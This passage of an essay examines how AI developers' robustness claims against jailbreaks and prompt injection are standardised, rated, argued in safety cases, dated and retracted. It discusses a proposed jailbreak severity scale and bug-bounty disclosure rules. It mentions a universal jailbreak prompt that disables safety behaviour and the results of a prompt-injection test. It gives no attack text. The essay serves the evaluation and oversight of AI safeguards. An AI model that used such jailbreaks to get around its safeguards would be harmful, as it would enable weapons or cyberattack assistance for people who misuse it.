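FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards along with the leaderboard. The standard requires developers to use reasonable, up-to-date safeguards so that no known or easily found version of the listed attacks reliably produces usable help with the weapons or cyberattacks in the test. FAR.AI chose a level that other companies' products already reach, so a developer can't claim the standard is impossible to meet.

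Timm and colleagues write that meeting the standard doesn't guarantee a secure model, while failing it guarantees "a lack of state-of-the-art security". As with the security claims that Herley examined, only a failure is conclusive. The name "minimal standard" also helps, because a company that advertises meeting it has to repeat the claim's main limit.

A developer could still train its filters on the listed techniques and remain vulnerable to others. FAR.AI has withheld some attacks and plans to revise the list, which makes this harder.

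### Rating how bad a jailbreak is

The dispute over Fable 5 was about how serious one jailbreak was, which neither a price nor a count can express. In early July, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies that have access to Mythos 5. The levels run from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The scale rates jailbreaks that somebody has already found, whereas a benchmark tests models, so the term "standardized benchmark", which Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) used for the plan, doesn't fit.

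Whoever rates a jailbreak gives it points on four axes:

| Axis | What it measures | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | It speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | How many kinds of target or task the technique works on | Many different ones |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | It works on the first or second try |
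| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | It is already public |

The points add up to a provisional level. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however easy it is to find and use. Raters may not lower the provisional level, but they may raise it, for example if a narrow technique uncovered a serious and previously unknown flaw in widely used software.

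One of the published examples imagines a jailbreak that leads a model to find Log4Shell, a real flaw in a very common piece of software that became public in December 2021. If a model had found it then, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have rated as severe. The same behaviour today rates zero, because every security scanner already detects the flaw. At the other end of the scale, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports an example rated CJS-4, a publicly shared prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many hacking tasks.

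The first axis matters most, because a zero there overrides everything else. It also matches Anthropic's defense in June that weaker models could find the same flaws as Fable 5. By that account, Amazon's technique would score at or near the bottom. The principle is sensible, since a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new does little harm. But the score depends on which flaws the raters test the technique on.

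The comparison with other tools could also improve a company's ratings only because its competitors' safeguards were poor. If a rival's model is easy to jailbreak, attackers already have its abilities, so a jailbreak of a better-protected model adds less and scores lower.

### Who should do the rating

Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the scale but object to companies grading reports about their own products. Companies like to announce that their models withstood outside testing, so they have a reason to rate a successful attack as minor. Many also use criteria that outsiders can't see. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want each developer to publish its criteria in enough detail for an expert to apply them and let an independent expert hear appeals. In the longer term, they propose a separate organisation to receive reports, rate them, alert every affected company and allow publication after a fix.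 CERT/CC, a coordination centre for reporting software security flaws, has played a similar role since 1988.

Resilient Cyber makes a similar point about ownership, and would prefer an industry body such as OWASP to run the scale. Its author is a founding member of OWASP's competing system, which makes that preference less surprising. The article's stronger criticism is that the jailbreak scale would give a technique the same rating whether the model answers customers' questions or controls a company's servers. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System, or CVSS, which has rated software flaws from 0 to 10 for nearly two decades, has the same gap. Many organisations used the CVSS score alone to decide what to fix first, although it didn't measure whether anyone was exploiting a flaw or whether their own systems were exposed to it.

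A severity rating also describes only the jailbreaks people have found. It would be more useful as part of a longer claim, such as "in 1,000 hours, 40 testers found nothing above CJS-1". A reader could then see the effort, the result and how much a jailbreak at or below that level might reveal.

### Safety cases

A company has to decide whether a model is safe enough to release, and no single test result can settle that. In industries such as nuclear power, operators use a structured document called a safety case to argue that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. They divide the main claim into smaller ones and attach evidence to each.

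For a chatbot with a filter against chemical weapons, the argument might run as follows:

1. An amateur would need correct answers to many questions in a row.
2. Only a universal jailbreak would provide them.
3. Finding one takes a skilled person weeks.
4. The company would notice and fix it before many people could copy it.
5. The remaining risk is therefore acceptable.

Each of the first four steps needs different evidence, and a bug bounty mainly tests the third. Writing out the steps makes it clear that a result of "no universal jailbreak found" supports only part of the argument. For hacking, the argument fails at the second step. The fifth step is a judgement about how much risk to accept, which no experiment can settle.

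Anthropic's report on its ASL-3 safeguards, the stricter protections it applies to more dangerous models, has much of this structure. It summarises the threat model, lists the safeguards, presents the evidence and then argues that the safeguards are sufficient overall. One heading reads "Large-Scale Human Red-Teaming Results on Earlier Classifier Versions", so a reader can tell from the table of contents alone that people had attacked an earlier version. This was much harder to tell from the abstract of the Constitutional Classifiers paper.

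A safety case can still mislead readers, because the company chooses the steps in the argument and may leave out the one that would fail. A long document can also discourage people from checking it, while its conclusion, "acceptably safe", is easy to repeat as a slogan. Outside reviewers would need access to the evidence and permission to publish their disagreements. It would also help if the company stated what finding would overturn each step, such as an amateur having a working universal jailbreak after two days.

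### Dates and withdrawals

Robustness claims go out of date because attackers learn, companies change their products and the available tools improve. Even an update meant to help can have mixed effects. When Grok 4.5 replaced Grok 4.3, the expert's universal jailbreaks in biology fell from ten to none, but in the other four subjects the number stayed about the same or rose. A claim about "Grok" that gave no version would have been wrong about one of the two versions.

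Every claim should therefore carry the date of the test and the version tested. Retesting whenever the interface changes, as Libon and colleagues advise, is a small burden for a company that already tests each release. Academics rarely have money to retest an old defense, so their papers could state when the last test took place. A company could also rerun the same old attacks every month and call the result current, so the date that matters is when someone last tried a new attack.

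Whether to withdraw a broken claim depends on what was claimed. A statement such as "these 600 attacks failed in March" should stay as a useful record. If an attack within a claim's scope succeeds, the authors should retract the claim wherever they still control the text. If the attack is out of scope, the claim can stand, but a note would warn readers who might have assumed the attack was covered. TAR roughly followed this approach when it narrowed its claim.

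Few others have a reason to follow them, because authors gain little from announcing that their defense failed. A refutations track like the one Schaeffer and colleagues propose could mark the paper instead. The mark should state which claim failed and under what threat model, because calling a defense "broken" without those details would be as vague as calling it "secure".

Companies' claims are harder to correct, because outsiders may not be free to reveal that a claim is false. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote the rules of Anthropic's bounty for weapons-related jailbreaks, which forbid participants to disclose their findings, "even resolved ones", without express consent. OpenAI's rules are similar. Secrecy makes sense until the company has fixed the weakness, but after that it mainly keeps the claim from being challenged. Anthropic's newer programme for hacking-related jailbreaks in Fable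 5 allows publication once the timing is agreed. Where participants must stay silent, a company that says nobody has found a universal jailbreak should at least promise to correct that statement if someone does.

### One sentence, rewritten

Suppose a team has built a filter called Gatepost, and its abstract contains this sentence:

> Gatepost protects AI agents from prompt injection, cutting attack success to 1% without reducing usefulness.

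"AI agents" and "prompt injection" have no limits, and the 1% has no starting point. Suppose the paper shows that the team tested one email agent on 600 published attacks, then asked people who knew the design to attack it. An accurate version would be:

> In March 2026, Gatepost cut the success rate of 600 published prompt injections against one email agent from 48% to 1%. Testers who knew Gatepost's design and had 200 attempts per task still succeeded on 19 of 50 tasks. With Gatepost, the agent completed 71% of its ordinary tasks, down from 74%.

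The new sentence is three times as long, though it replaces several that the abstract would otherwise need. All its figures describe the same version of the system. If the team had not run the second test, the sentence would need to say that nobody had tested the system against attackers who knew the design.

A news story needs something shorter:

> With a new filter, an AI email assistant resisted almost all of a standard set of attacks, but testers who knew how the filter worked still succeeded on more than a third of the tasks they tried.

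This version leaves out the number of attempts and the small loss of usefulness, which few newspaper readers need. It also avoids saying that the filter stopped 99% of the attacks, because 312 of the 600 had failed without it. If an editor cuts everything after the first comma following "attacks", readers will still know that the assistant was tested only against a standard set.
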